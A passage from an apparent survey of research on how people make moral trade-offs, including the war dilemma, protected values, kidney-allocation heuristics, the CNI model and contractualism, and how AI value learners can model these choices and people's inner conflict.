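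Guzmán and colleagues also argue that people could not have made such consistent judgments by conscious reasoning. The scenarios contain 29 solutions, so a person would have to keep track of up to 435 relations between them to avoid contradictions. The researchers conclude that a nonconscious system must make these judgments, and that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that respect GARP.

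That conclusion is too strong, because a simple rule can pass the test without any record of earlier answers. Someone who always chose the middle option, and took the one that saves more soldiers when there were two in the middle, would never violate GARP in the 21 scenarios. These choices also maximise a function that depends mainly on c multiplied by s. The rule cannot explain all the results, because it does not depend on whether the soldiers had volunteered, and 78 per cent of participants gave different answers in their two frames. But some of the consistent compromisers may have used a rule like this. Satisfying GARP shows that one function could have produced a person's choices, but it does not show that their mind calculated a function.

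What people were being consistent about is also debatable. The researchers counted civilians spared rather than killed, and the number at risk differs between scenarios. In the two-choice example, sparing 2 million civilians means killing 1 million in one scenario and 2 million in the other. If the participant cared about the number of deaths, her two choices would not contradict each other. This does not explain why so many people passed the test, but a test based on deaths might classify some of them differently.

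### What the fitted weights mean

Guzmán and colleagues then estimated a rightness function from the average answer to each scenario in each frame. Economists often use a function of this form to describe how people divide a budget between two goods:

v = α^(1/σ) · c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · s^((σ−1)/σ)

The number α is the weight on civilians' lives. It lies between 0 and 1, and at 0.5 civilians and soldiers count equally. The number σ measures how strongly people respond when each civilian death saves more soldiers. The estimates were:

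| Frame | α | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war, soldiers were conscripts | 0.49 | 1.98 |
| Civilians opposed the war, soldiers were conscripts (baseline) | 0.61 | 1.99 |
| Civilians opposed the war, soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 1.88 |

The weight on civilians changed a good deal from frame to frame, while σ stayed close to 2. If we round it to 2, the powers become square roots:

v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

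To see what the weights imply, take the scenario in which 2 million civilians and 7 million soldiers are at risk, and each civilian death saves 3.5 soldiers. The available solutions lie on the line

s = 7 − 3.5c

At the best point on this line, sparing a few more civilians would add as much rightness as the resulting deaths of soldiers would take away. With a little calculus, this condition becomes

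s / c = 3.5² × (1 − α) / α

In the baseline frame, α is 0.61 and the ratio is about 7.8. Combining this with the equation for the line gives c ≈ 0.62 and s ≈ 4.8, so the most right solution is to spare about 620,000 civilians and save 4.8 million soldiers. If the soldiers volunteered, α is 0.80 and the ratio falls to about 3.1, which gives c ≈ 1.07 and s ≈ 3.3. Compared with the baseline, this solution spares about 450,000 more civilians, but about 1.6 million more soldiers die.

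Under this function, the number of soldiers that one more civilian is worth depends on how many of each are already safe, whereas the linear score u(x) = w·x keeps that number fixed. In the baseline frame, if equal numbers of civilians and soldiers were safe, one more civilian would be worth about 1.25 soldiers. At the solution above, where far more soldiers than civilians are safe, one more civilian is worth 3.5. When the options lie on a straight line, a linear score is highest at one of the two ends, unless all the options tie. A learner that used a linear model would therefore have to treat a compromise as an error or a tie, even if the person chose it every time.

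The function describes the average answer and may not describe any particular person. In the scenario just worked through, participants had to choose between sparing 2 million civilians, 1 million or none. The average would be the same if 31 per cent of them spared all the civilians and 69 per cent saved all the soldiers, even though nobody compromised. The evidence that individuals compromise therefore comes from their separate answers, not from the close fit between the function and the averages.

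### The dispute with Greene

Greene replied in a 2023 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, arguing that his theory leaves room for compromise judgements. Guzmán and his co-authors responded a few months later in *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), which also sets out part of Greene's case. Greene held that his model allows people to respond to incentives, and he cited his 2014 paper with Shenhav, in which people integrate their emotional aversion to an act with their assessment of its benefits.

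Cosmides and colleagues reply that Greene did not address their main finding, that people who compromise also respect GARP. They add that the 2014 paper examined only how acceptable people found extreme acts. It did not discuss compromises, and its model could not predict how many civilians a person would think it right to kill. It also included no process for finding the best available option, which is what keeps choices consistent in Cosmides and colleagues' theory.

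Cosmides and colleagues make the stronger case about the 2012 idea. If people could not weigh the prohibition on killing civilians against anything else, they would not have made so many systematic compromises. But the war dilemma may not refute every version of the dual-process model. Emotion and calculation could both contribute to the weights that a further process then uses to find a compromise. Greene's 2014 paper may be too vague to predict the results, but a more precise theory of the same kind might predict them.

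The war dilemma may also provoke less emotion than the footbridge case, because participants judged what a foreign country should do and did not imagine pushing anyone themselves. Greene writes in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that the feeling that an act is wrong depends partly on whether it involves pushing someone or flipping a switch. Guzmán and colleagues, however, expected the bombing of civilians to provoke a strong reaction, since it caused moral outrage in the Second World War and led to a revision of the Geneva accords. A better test would combine direct physical harm with intermediate options.

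Greene no longer describes the two processes in his original model as fast and slow, because he accepts growing evidence that utilitarian judgements are no slower than deontological ones. He still thinks the processes are distinct, mainly because of studies of people with brain damage. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have weaker emotional responses, are far more likely than others to make utilitarian judgements, while patients with damage to the hippocampus are far more likely to make deontological ones. Greene adds that both responses come to mind quickly and that people need further processing to decide between them. The trade-off system could explain that further processing, in which case the two accounts would conflict less than the exchange of letters suggests.

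### Wider doubts about the dual-process model

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, raise the more basic objection that researchers have not tested the dual-process model properly, because they infer how people reasoned from which option they chose. If someone flips the switch, researchers record a utilitarian judgement and take it as a sign of utilitarian reasoning.

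This inference assumes that people reason only about consequences or prohibitions, and not, for example, about what a good person would do. It also assumes that each way of reasoning always leads to the same choice, and that people never make a mistake in carrying it out. If half the participants in a study flip the switch, researchers might conclude that half reasoned as utilitarians. But the result would be the same if everyone had answered at random, or if everyone had tried to save the most lives and half had made an error.

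Quinlan and Cohen apply the same criticism to the 2001 brain-imaging study that made the model famous. Greene and his colleagues found more activity in areas they associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge than when they considered cases like the switch. The theory requires that people who approved of pushing the man used different parts of their brain from people who disapproved, but the study only shows a difference between the cases. The studies of brain damage are better evidence on this point, because they compare the answers that different people give. But researchers who use them to identify the underlying reasoning still have to interpret each answer as utilitarian or deontological.

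Some recent work also casts doubt on the link between reasoning and utilitarian judgement. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports an experiment in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. The dual-process model would instead predict that reflection favours the greater good. *Rethinking Moral Judgment* (2026) argues that the contributions of reason and emotion differ only in degree. It discusses a German police chief, Daschner, who had to weigh the life of a kidnapped child against the wrongness of threatening the kidnapper with torture.

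Quinlan and Cohen's criticism applies less to the work of Guzmán and colleagues. Although they label the extreme options utilitarian and deontological, their test for consistency does not depend on these labels. It also uses 21 related choices, which can rule out many explanations that would fit a single choice. But they still infer a mental process from what people chose, as the rule of always taking the middle option shows.

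### Replications and limits

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) partly replicates the original experiment. Its participants were 62 American military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. The cadets then judged a version of the war dilemma with five options, three of which were compromises. Before receiving any advice about it, 61 per cent chose a compromise. This supports the finding that compromises are common, in a group with more reason than most to take such questions seriously. But each cadet judged only one scenario, so the study could not test whether their compromises were consistent. The evidence for consistency still appears to come only from the original experiment.

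The cadets' judgements were also easy to shift. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Just over half of the 30 ended up where they had started. The robot adviser had about as much influence as the human one. The advice may have changed how much weight the cadets gave to civilians, or some may simply have deferred to a teammate.

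A person can also be consistent in one format and contradict themselves in another. In one reversal that Landy and colleagues found, people who rated one act at a time thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one person indirectly to save a few. When they saw the two acts together, they thought the indirect killing was worse. Guzmán and colleagues used the same format throughout, so their results do not show whether people's rightness functions would stay the same if the format changed. In their theory, people build a new function for each situation, so such reversals are possible, but the theory does not predict when they will occur.

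The original experiment also covers only one kind of dilemma. Both values concern lives, which people can count and compare. The kidney case requires comparing years of life with the needs of two children, and other conflicts set honesty against kindness or loyalty against fairness. People may find it harder to trade off such different things consistently. Some may refuse to trade at all, and a rule such as sparing as many civilians as possible, however many soldiers die, does not fit the smooth functions that Guzmán and colleagues use. The stakes in the experiment were also hypothetical.

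Even within this dilemma, the results do not show that a person has one fixed set of weights. Participants answered all the questions in a single session, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have used the same weights a week later. Other studies have found that many people change their answers to hard cases. In this experiment, the frames changed the weights within minutes. Among the participants whose answers differed between the conscript and volunteer frames, 49 per cent made no violations in either one, which means they applied a consistent standard within each frame but a different standard in each.

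A learner that ignored whether the soldiers were conscripts or volunteers would mispredict people's judgements about both. Suppose it combined the answers about the two groups and settled on a weight of 0.70 for civilians. In the scenario with 7 million soldiers at risk, it would predict that people want to spare 800,000 civilians in both cases, whereas the fitted functions give about 620,000 for conscripts and 1.07 million for volunteers. The designer could correct this by including the soldiers' willingness as a feature, but would first have to know that it mattered. Guzmán and colleagues do not yet have a general theory of which features matter, because they leave open how MV turns the facts of a situation into weights.

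## Rules, protected values and justified exceptions

The weighted sums that researchers usually fit to people's choices cannot describe every way people settle a moral conflict. Some people refuse certain trades however large the benefit. Others apply a simple rule that ignores most of the facts, or look for a solution that everyone affected would accept. A learner that fits weights to these people's choices may predict many of the choices correctly and still be badly wrong about the next case.

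### Values that people refuse to trade

Suppose a patient offers a hospital $1 million to move him ahead of someone who needs a kidney more urgently. A committee member refuses, and refuses again when the patient raises the offer to $10 million. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, call a value protected if people resist trading it for other values, especially economic ones. They propose that protected values come from rules about actions, so people care about both the results of a transaction and whether they take part in it.

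A learner could fit both refusals by making the weight on urgency very large compared with the weight on money. But the refusals set only a minimum for the ratio of the two weights. Above that minimum, the estimate depends on the penalty for large weights. The model would predict that the committee member gives in at some price, perhaps $50 million, although nothing in her answers supports this. It would also infer that she sees little value in money for the hospital, although she might be delighted to receive the same $1 million as an unconditional gift.

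Giving protected values infinite weight would not solve the problem. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues observe that people with protected values seem to act as if those values had infinite utility, but doubt that the idea is coherent. If a value had infinite weight, the slightest risk to it would matter more than everything else in a person's life. If two such values conflicted, neither could outweigh the other.

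Psychologists such as Philip Tetlock call an exchange of something sacred for something ordinary, such as money, a taboo trade-off. According to the research that *Big Data in Insurance* reviews, people often respond to such trade-offs with anger or moral outrage. They either refuse any compromise or demand an extremely high price.

But these refusals can also change. In *How serious are expressions of protected values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked people who said that a trade should never be allowed to imagine cases in which it would be acceptable. This made people less likely to treat the value as protected, and *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* quotes Baron and Leshner's description of protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". People were also less likely to insist on a protected value when the violation was small or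 improbable. They settled conflicts between two protected values much as they settled other conflicts, though they tended to think that such conflicts do not really happen.

So people who say "never" may sometimes mean "not in any case I can think of". A designer could ask them for counterexamples before treating a refusal as absolute. The designer would then have to make a normative assumption about whether someone who finds a counterexample has corrected an exaggeration or let a researcher talk them out of a conviction.

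People's answers also depend on the format of the question. Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated a harmful decision by itself, their approval depended partly on whether they endorsed moral rules. When they evaluated both choices together, their approval depended on the total harm, not on whether someone did the harm or allowed it. Pairwise comparisons always show two options together, so they may make people seem more willing to make trade-offs than they would if they judged each option separately.

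A rule can also forbid trades only when a value is below some threshold. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* describes the view that moral obligations set such thresholds. Below the threshold, no gain in another value can compensate for a loss, but above it people may make trades. For example, a committee might give the next kidney to anyone with less than a year to live, and weigh years of life gained against number of dependents only when nobody is that ill. A learner whose data included only stable patients would never discover the threshold.

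### Rules of thumb in kidney decisions

People also depart from weighted sums to make a hard decision easier. In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 10 of the 20 participants applied thresholds or other transformations to patients' features. One cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that whether one child or two lost a parent, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Some learned from the interviewer that patients survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average, and counted waiting time only once it reached that range.

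We can see what a learner would get wrong by using the earlier invented weights of 0.08 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each dependent. Suppose one patient would gain 15 years and has one dependent, while another would gain 10 years and has three. The weighted sum is 1.7 for the first patient and 2.3 for the second, so it favours the second. Someone who cares whether a patient has any dependents, but not how many, would see the two as equal in that respect and choose the first patient for the extra years.

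Other interviewees put the features in order of importance. One looked at years of life first and considered dependents "only if the first factor is close". This sounds like a weighted sum with a very large weight on years, but it can produce choices that no scoring system could. Suppose that "close" means a difference of less than five years, and that three patients need a kidney:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
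|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 2 |
| G | 14 | 1 |
| H | 18 | 0 |

F and G are close on years, so the person chooses F over G based on dependents. G and H are also close on years, so the person chooses G over H, again based on dependents. But F and H differ by eight years, so the person chooses H over F. Any model that gives each patient a score would have to treat at least one of these choices as an error, although the person followed the same rule every time.

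A third method is to count points. One interviewee gave one patient "3 pros" for dependents, years of life and normal weight, and the other patient two points for work hours and waiting time, but also thought that dependents and years counted for more. Pure counting ignores the size of each difference. Suppose that Patient A would gain 11 years, has no children and had three drinks a day, while Patient B would gain 10 years, has two children and had four drinks a day. Patient A wins by two points to one, even though the differences in years and drinking are trivial. The weighted sum, with the earlier weight of −0.3 for each daily drink, would favour Patient B because of the children.

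Interviewees also gave a feature more or less weight depending on the rest of the case. Two thought that child dependents matter only when the children are young, or when the patient is young enough for that to be likely. Another gave waiting time more weight in one pair of patients than in the previous pair because the two patients were more alike in other ways. A standard weighted sum would miss both patterns because its weights are fixed. Yet many of the same people said they assigned weights, so a designer cannot choose a model just by asking people which one they use.

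### Learning the rules from people's choices

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to recover such rules from pairwise comparisons. Their model first edits each feature and then adds up the results:

u(x) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d)

Here x₁ to x_d are the patient's features, and each h is an editing rule that the program learns for one feature. If every h multiplies its feature by a weight, the result is an ordinary weighted sum. But h could also be 0 for a patient with no dependents and 1 for a patient with one or more, or it could rise more and more slowly as the years increase. In a more flexible version, the rule for one feature can depend on the value of another. The model then predicts choices from the scores, often with the Bradley-Terry formula.

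Cousins and colleagues prove that a model of this general form follows from a few conditions on a person's choices. The order in which the patients appear must make no difference. The chance of choosing F over H must follow from the chances of choosing F over G and G over H. And if we know the effect of changing each of two features, we must be able to work out the effect of changing both. (There is also a technical condition on which probabilities can occur.)

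They tested the model on the choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected, using 15 people from the first study and 40 from the second. For each person, they fitted several kinds of model to 70 per cent of the answers and predicted the rest. They also invented five decision-makers who followed rules from the interviews, with some random noise, and generated 1,000 choices for each. The figures are the average percentage of correct predictions:

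| Model | First study | Second study | Invented decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests) | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Edited features, then a sum | 90 | 90 | 89 |

The new model predicted the invented decision-makers' choices better than the weighted sum did, but for real people its advantage was at most one percentage point. Perhaps the real participants rarely used such rules, or the pairs they judged rarely revealed the difference between the models. As patients F, G and H show, that difference can depend on a particular combination of cases, which random pairs may not contain. People also change their answers to close cases, so no model could predict every choice.

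Cousins and colleagues emphasise the advantage that people can inspect the editing rules. For one participant, the model inferred that having one dependent instead of none mattered far more than having two instead of one, and that years gained counted only if a patient had no dependents. A weighted sum could not reveal either pattern. But the new model predicted this person's decisions correctly 78 per cent of the time and the weighted sum 76 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated tests. The rules are a plausible account of how this person decided, but nobody asked the person whether it was accurate. Cousins and colleagues say their models need testing with users.

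The model also cannot represent the person who prefers F to G, G to H, and H to F, because it still gives each patient a score. Cousins and colleagues accept that people sometimes violate the conditions, and ask whether excluding such choices aligns a system with how people actually decide or with an idealised version of it.

### Separating norms, consequences and inaction

People may sometimes refuse a trade-off because they prefer not to interfere, rather than because they are following a moral rule. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* reports an experiment in which 72 per cent of people thought it acceptable to divert a trolley from five people towards one, but only 28 per cent thought it acceptable to divert it from one person towards another. If people cared only about the number of deaths, they would have been indifferent in the second case. Those who objected may have been following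 a rule against killing, or they may have disliked changing the situation for no benefit.

The CNI model separates these explanations. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe it as a measure of three things: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Researchers write each dilemma in four versions. In one set, you direct a hospital in a developing country where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus:

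| Version | Possible action | What the virus does to others | Consequences favour | Norms favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give the student a drug that stops the virus spreading but will kill her | Kills children and old people | Acting | Not acting |
| 2 | Give her the same drug | Causes stomach cramps | Not acting | Not acting |
| 3 | Take her out of quarantine for treatment that will save her life | Causes stomach cramps | Acting | Acting |
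| 4 | Take her out of quarantine for the same treatment | Kills children and old people | Not acting | Acting |

The usual trolley cases resemble version 1, so researchers cannot tell whether someone who refuses to act is following a norm or just prefers inaction. Nor can they tell whether someone who approves of acting cares a lot about saving lives or very little about killing. Gawronski and Ng give the example of people with psychopathic traits, who more often accept sacrificing one person to save several, probably because harming someone troubles them less and not because they care more about the greater good.

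In the model, consequences determine a person's answer with probability C. If they do not, norms determine it with probability N. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability I. Write r for the chance that neither consequences nor norms determine the answer and the person chooses to act anyway:

r = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

The chances of acting in the four versions are then

- Version 1: C + r
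- Version 2: r
- Version 3: C + (1 − C)N + r
- Version 4: (1 − C)N + r

Suppose someone facing many dilemmas chooses to act 44, 14, 79 and 49 per cent of the time in versions 1 to 4. Subtracting version 2 from version 1 gives C = 0.30. Subtracting version 2 from version 4 gives 0.35, which equals (1 − C)N, so N = 0.5. The value of r then gives I = 0.6, a slight preference for inaction. Someone else who acts 44 per cent of the time in every version has C = 0, N = 0 and I = 0.56. A study that used only version 1 would find no difference between these two people.

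Gawronski and Ng report that when people took the test twice, a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I. The C and N scores were more stable than the ratings of single dilemmas that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong studied, perhaps because each score combines answers to many dilemmas. A person's general sensitivity to norms may therefore be easier to learn than their verdict on one hard case.

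The model is less useful for predicting that verdict. It records only whether the benefits exceed the costs, so it cannot show how many lives would justify breaking a norm. It also leaves out compromises. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, add that researchers did not originally design this approach to measure individuals, and that using it to do so takes many dilemmas and gives scores only weakly and inconsistently related to established scales. They instead ask people, just after a decision, how far they relied on rules and on weighing costs and benefits. They find that the two are independent, so someone who relies heavily on one may also rely heavily on the other. The answers give a learner information about a single decision, provided that people know how they made it.

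### Exceptions and what everyone would agree to

None of these models explains why people think some exceptions to a rule are justified. One person interviewed about kidney allocation valued time on the waiting list but said that a new patient with a year to live "has to trump somebody who's been on the list for 10 years" but needs the kidney less. A learner could add a weight for urgency, but it would need another correction for the next exception and could not predict which exceptions people will accept.

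Levine, Chater and colleagues argue in *Resource-rational contractualism* that people's moral judgements approximate what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate rationally. Actual negotiation usually takes too much time and effort, so people use shortcuts, such as imagining how the negotiation would go or adopting a general rule and reusing it. When circumstances change, they may revise the rule or set it aside, as if they were renegotiating.

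On this theory, a queue is a low-effort substitute for negotiating over every place in it. If everyone on the kidney waiting list had to agree on rules before knowing how ill they would become, they might well accept an exception for patients close to death, since any of them could be such a patient. They would be less likely to accept an exception for patients who offer the hospital money. The theory could therefore explain, without giving each exception its own weight, why a person allows one and rejects another.

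Levine and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution to show what rational people might agree to. It chooses the option that maximises the product of each person's gain compared with having no agreement. Suppose that two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person has no reason to agree. If the first person receives t tokens, the product is

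t × 2(10 − t)

This is highest when t = 5, so they split the tokens equally and receive $5 and $10. Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people dividing resources chose roughly the split this solution predicts and thought it fair.

The main difficulty is that bargaining favours people who lose little by walking away. A patient who will soon die without a kidney has the weakest position, so a negotiation between patients who already know their condition could give that patient less, contrary to the interviewee's judgement. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people think those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights, and they do not claim that their theory explains every part of moral thinking.

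*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people prefer the option with the larger total or the larger product of the groups' benefits. Participants chose the "best compromise" for three equally large groups of people. In one example, a proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first proposal has the larger total (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). When one option had the larger total and another had the larger product, people strongly preferred the one with the larger product.

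Asking people for a compromise may have encouraged them to choose more equal options. The conflict was also between groups, and conflicts between one person's values may work differently. Moore and colleagues mention philosophers who suggest treating rival ethical theories in one person's mind like parties to an agreement, but the experiment did not test this.

A learner can represent this preference without simulating a negotiation. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so the learner would only have to replace each group's benefit with its logarithm and add up the results, as the model of Cousins and colleagues allows. A learner that added up the original amounts would get these cases wrong. But a designer would still have to decide whose agreement matters and what counts as a gain, because the formula needs both as inputs.

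If people's rules are shortcuts, it is unclear whether a system should copy them. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue that ethical theories are efficient strategies for reasoners with limited time and information, and that a system that imitates human judgements may inherit those limits. They would prefer a system's moral reasoning to improve as its capacity grows. Their argument is theoretical and requires a standard that the shortcuts approximate. A system that worked out for itself what everyone would agree to could override a rule that people had good reasons to keep.

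### Telling the accounts apart

Many ordinary cases cannot distinguish these accounts, because the accounts lead to the same verdict. When Moore and colleagues generated every scenario with three possible levels of benefit, the proposal with the highest total differed from the one with the highest product in only 0.8 per cent of them. With randomly chosen benefits, the figure was about 17 per cent. Researchers therefore need to look for cases where the accounts lead to different verdicts.

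In the kidney cases, researchers could raise one patient's dependents from one to three. This should affect people who weigh the number of dependents, but not people who consider only whether a patient has any. To distinguish a protected value from a very high price, researchers could keep raising the amount a patient offers the hospital, although no number of refusals would prove that the value was absolute. They could also tell participants that the patient who had waited longest was willing to let someone else go first. If people are trying to find what everyone affected would accept, this should change their judgement even though both patients' medical details stay the same. When what is at stake can be divided, researchers could add intermediate options. The trade-off system predicts that people will often choose these options, and the CNI model leaves them out.

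Researchers have made only some of these comparisons on the same data. Cousins and colleagues compared weighted sums, decision trees and edited features on the same kidney choices, and found little difference in accuracy between weighted sums and edited features. Moore and colleagues compared totals with products on the same proposals and found a clear preference, but only for conflicts between groups. None of the studies discussed here tests protected values, the CNI model, contractualism and the trade-off system all on one set of judgements. Such a test would have to analyse each person separately, because the kidney interviewees differed in their methods and some changed method between pairs of patients.

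## Learning methods that record a person's inner conflict

Most learners receive only a list of the options a person chose, and two very different people can produce the same list.

In the kidney case without the drinking, Patient A would gain 20 years of life and has no children, while Patient B would gain 10 years and has two young children. Two hypothetical people, Nadia and Tom, each judge this pair ten times and choose Patient A five times. Nadia cares a great deal about both the years gained and the children, and she finds the choice agonising. Tom thinks a kidney should go to whoever will die soonest without one. The two patients are equally ill, so he sees little reason to favour either and picks one without much thought.

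A Bradley-Terry model fitted to either person's answers would give the two patients equal scores. If Patient B's children turned out to be grown up, Nadia would choose Patient A without hesitation, because nothing she cares about would favour Patient B any more. Tom would still be indifferent. A model given only their evenly split answers would have to make the same prediction for both people, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

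More comparisons would help, because Nadia responds strongly to years and children when the two don't conflict, while Tom responds to urgency. But a learner that knew who was torn could find this out with fewer questions and avoid some errors that extra comparisons would not correct.

### Several rankings instead of one

Flanigan and Si base their model on internal pluralism, the view that one person judges by several authoritative priorities that may not reduce to a single ranking. Each priority in the model ranks whole decision rules. A rule for allocating kidneys, for example, specifies who gets the kidney in every possible case. A priority on years of life ranks rules by how many years they would save on average, and a priority on fair shares ranks them by how close they come to giving each age group its share. The person also gives each priority a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

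To see which patient a priority favours in one case, we compare two rules that make the same decisions in every other case, whatever those decisions are. In this case, one rule gives the kidney to Patient A and the other gives it to Patient B. The priority favours the patient who gets the kidney under the higher-ranked rule, and the gap between the rules measures how strongly. For a priority on years, the gap doesn't depend on the other decisions, because ten extra years in this case always add ten years to the total. Flanigan and Si call such a priority perfectly separable.

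The model then adds up the evidence for each patient without letting the two sides cancel out:

s⁺ = sum of (weight × gap) over the priorities that favour Patient A

s⁻ = sum of (weight × gap) over the priorities that favour Patient B

The total, r = s⁺ + s⁻, measures how much is at stake by the person's own standards. The difference, κ = s⁺ − s⁻, measures how clearly one side wins. The person is then in one of three states:

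- indifference, if r is below a threshold t
- conflict, if r is at least t but the size of κ is less than a fraction f of r
- a decision for the side with more evidence, in all other cases.

To apply this to Nadia and Tom, we can measure each feature from 0 to 1, with 20 years or four children counting as 1. The patients then differ by 0.5 on each. Nadia gives years and children a weight of 0.5 each. Tom gives them 0.05 each and gives urgency 0.9. If t and f are both 0.2, the model produces these results:

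| Person and case | s⁺ | s⁻ | r | κ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, original pair | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | Conflict |
| Tom, original pair | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0 | Indifference |
| Nadia, children grown up | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Chooses Patient A |
| Tom, children grown up | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | Indifference |
| Nadia, Patient B would gain only six years | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Conflict |

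The last row shows why more comparisons may not be enough. With the amount of noise that Flanigan and Si use in their simulations, a Bradley-Terry model with Nadia's weights would give her a 73 per cent chance of choosing Patient A. But Nadia is still torn, because four more years do not settle a choice with strong reasons on both sides. If she picks at random whenever she is torn, her answers will split evenly here, as in the original case. A model fitted to those answers would tend to give years little weight, and would then underestimate how firmly she would choose Patient A once the children were grown up. Modelling conflict would keep the learner from treating a balance of strong reasons as a lack of reasons, which is the main reason to expect it to improve predictions in new cases.

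Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models that compare noisy scores are a special case of their model, in which every priority is perfectly separable and both thresholds are zero. If the thresholds are zero, r can never fall below t, and κ can never be smaller than a fraction f of r, so neither indifference nor conflict can occur. If the priorities are also separable, κ is the weighted sum of all the gaps, with those that favour Patient B counted as negative. This sum is the difference between two scores, as in Bradley-Terry. They also prove the converse, that any Bradley-Terry model matches a priority model with these two restrictions. The proof does not show how often real people meet the restrictions.

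Their model treats all priorities as the same kind, so it has no separate category for a value that a person refuses to trade off against others. A designer can approximate such a value with a very large weight, but this has the drawbacks described earlier for protected values.

### Priorities that single cases cannot reveal

Someone who wants each age group to receive a fair share of kidneys has an inseparable priority, which means that the right choice in one case depends on what the rule does in others. Suppose two kidneys are available, each with an older and a younger candidate, and a respondent wants 55 per cent of kidneys to go to older patients and 45 per cent to younger ones. We can score a rule by squaring the difference between each group's share and its target, adding the two squares and making the total negative. Giving one kidney to each group scores −0.005, giving both to older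 patients scores −0.405, and giving both to younger patients scores −0.605.

When the respondent compares the two candidates for one kidney, the better choice depends on where the other kidney goes:

| Other kidney goes to | Score if the older patient gets this one | Score if the younger patient gets this one | Gap in favour of the older patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The younger patient | −0.005 | −0.605 | +0.6 |
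| The older patient | −0.405 | −0.005 | −0.4 |

The question does not mention the other kidney. If the respondent averages over the two possibilities, the gap is +0.1, so they lean slightly towards the older patient. They lean the same way when asked about the other kidney. A learner that assumes separable priorities can fit both answers perfectly with the rule that older patients always come first. That rule would give both kidneys to older patients, although the respondent wanted them to have little more than half.

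If the respondent wants an exactly even split, the gaps of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel out. Flanigan and Si prove that removing such a priority from the model changes only how noisy the person's answers seem, so no learner could recover its weight from comparisons of single cases, even with unlimited answers. They give the example of someone who cares almost entirely about equal shares and very slightly about their own family. If the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, the learner detects only the concern for family and gives everything to the relative. By the person's own weights, that rule scores 0.01, while an even split scores 0.995.

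The complete loss of a priority comes from a small constructed example with two goods and two recipients. In larger problems, the two sides may not balance exactly, and the answers would then mislead the learner instead of giving it no information. The proof also assumes that people give equal weight to every way the other cases might be decided, but real respondents may have expectations about those cases. For example, someone who believes that hospitals usually favour the young might choose the older patient to compensate. A learner that knew about this belief could infer something about the person's priorities from that choice.

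Inseparable priorities could also explain some of the inconsistency in people's answers. A respondent who has just given three kidneys to young patients may decide it is an older patient's turn. If the same two patients had come first, the respondent might have chosen the younger one. Flanigan and Si mention this kind of mismatch as one possible source of apparent inconsistency but do not test whether it occurs.

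### What forced answers cost

To estimate how much harm forcing an answer does, Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people who each weighted five features differently. In each case, five candidates competed for one place, and the program asked which of two candidates should get it. The learner assumed a Bradley-Terry model, which the simulated people followed when they had a clear preference but not when they were torn or indifferent. In those cases, they either tossed a coin, went by the highest of their priorities that could decide between the two, or chose the candidate most like themselves. The second method resembles that of the kidney interviewee who based a difficult choice on years of life.

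The researchers used the simulated person's own weights to measure how much worse the learned rule's choices were. The average figures below are shares of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case figures measure the most harmful mistake the rule could make as a share of the largest possible gap.

| How people answered when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
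| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Went by their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so forced answers may be good enough for a system that makes many minor decisions. The worst-case losses matter more when a single mistake could deprive someone of a kidney. The learned weights were also less accurate than the learned choices, with errors of 14 to 24 per cent of the maximum. For example, when people fell back on their most important priority, the learner overestimated that priority's weight by 0.13 on average. A designer who relied on the weights to understand what someone values would be misled, even if most of the system's choices were right.

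In a second set of simulations, people could report that they were undecided. Such a report can contain more information than a choice. If Nadia chooses Patient A in the original pair, a learner that uses the Bradley-Terry model can infer only that she probably gives years more weight than children. If she reports that she is torn, a learner given f = 0.2 can infer that her weight on years is between two-thirds and one and a half times her weight on children.

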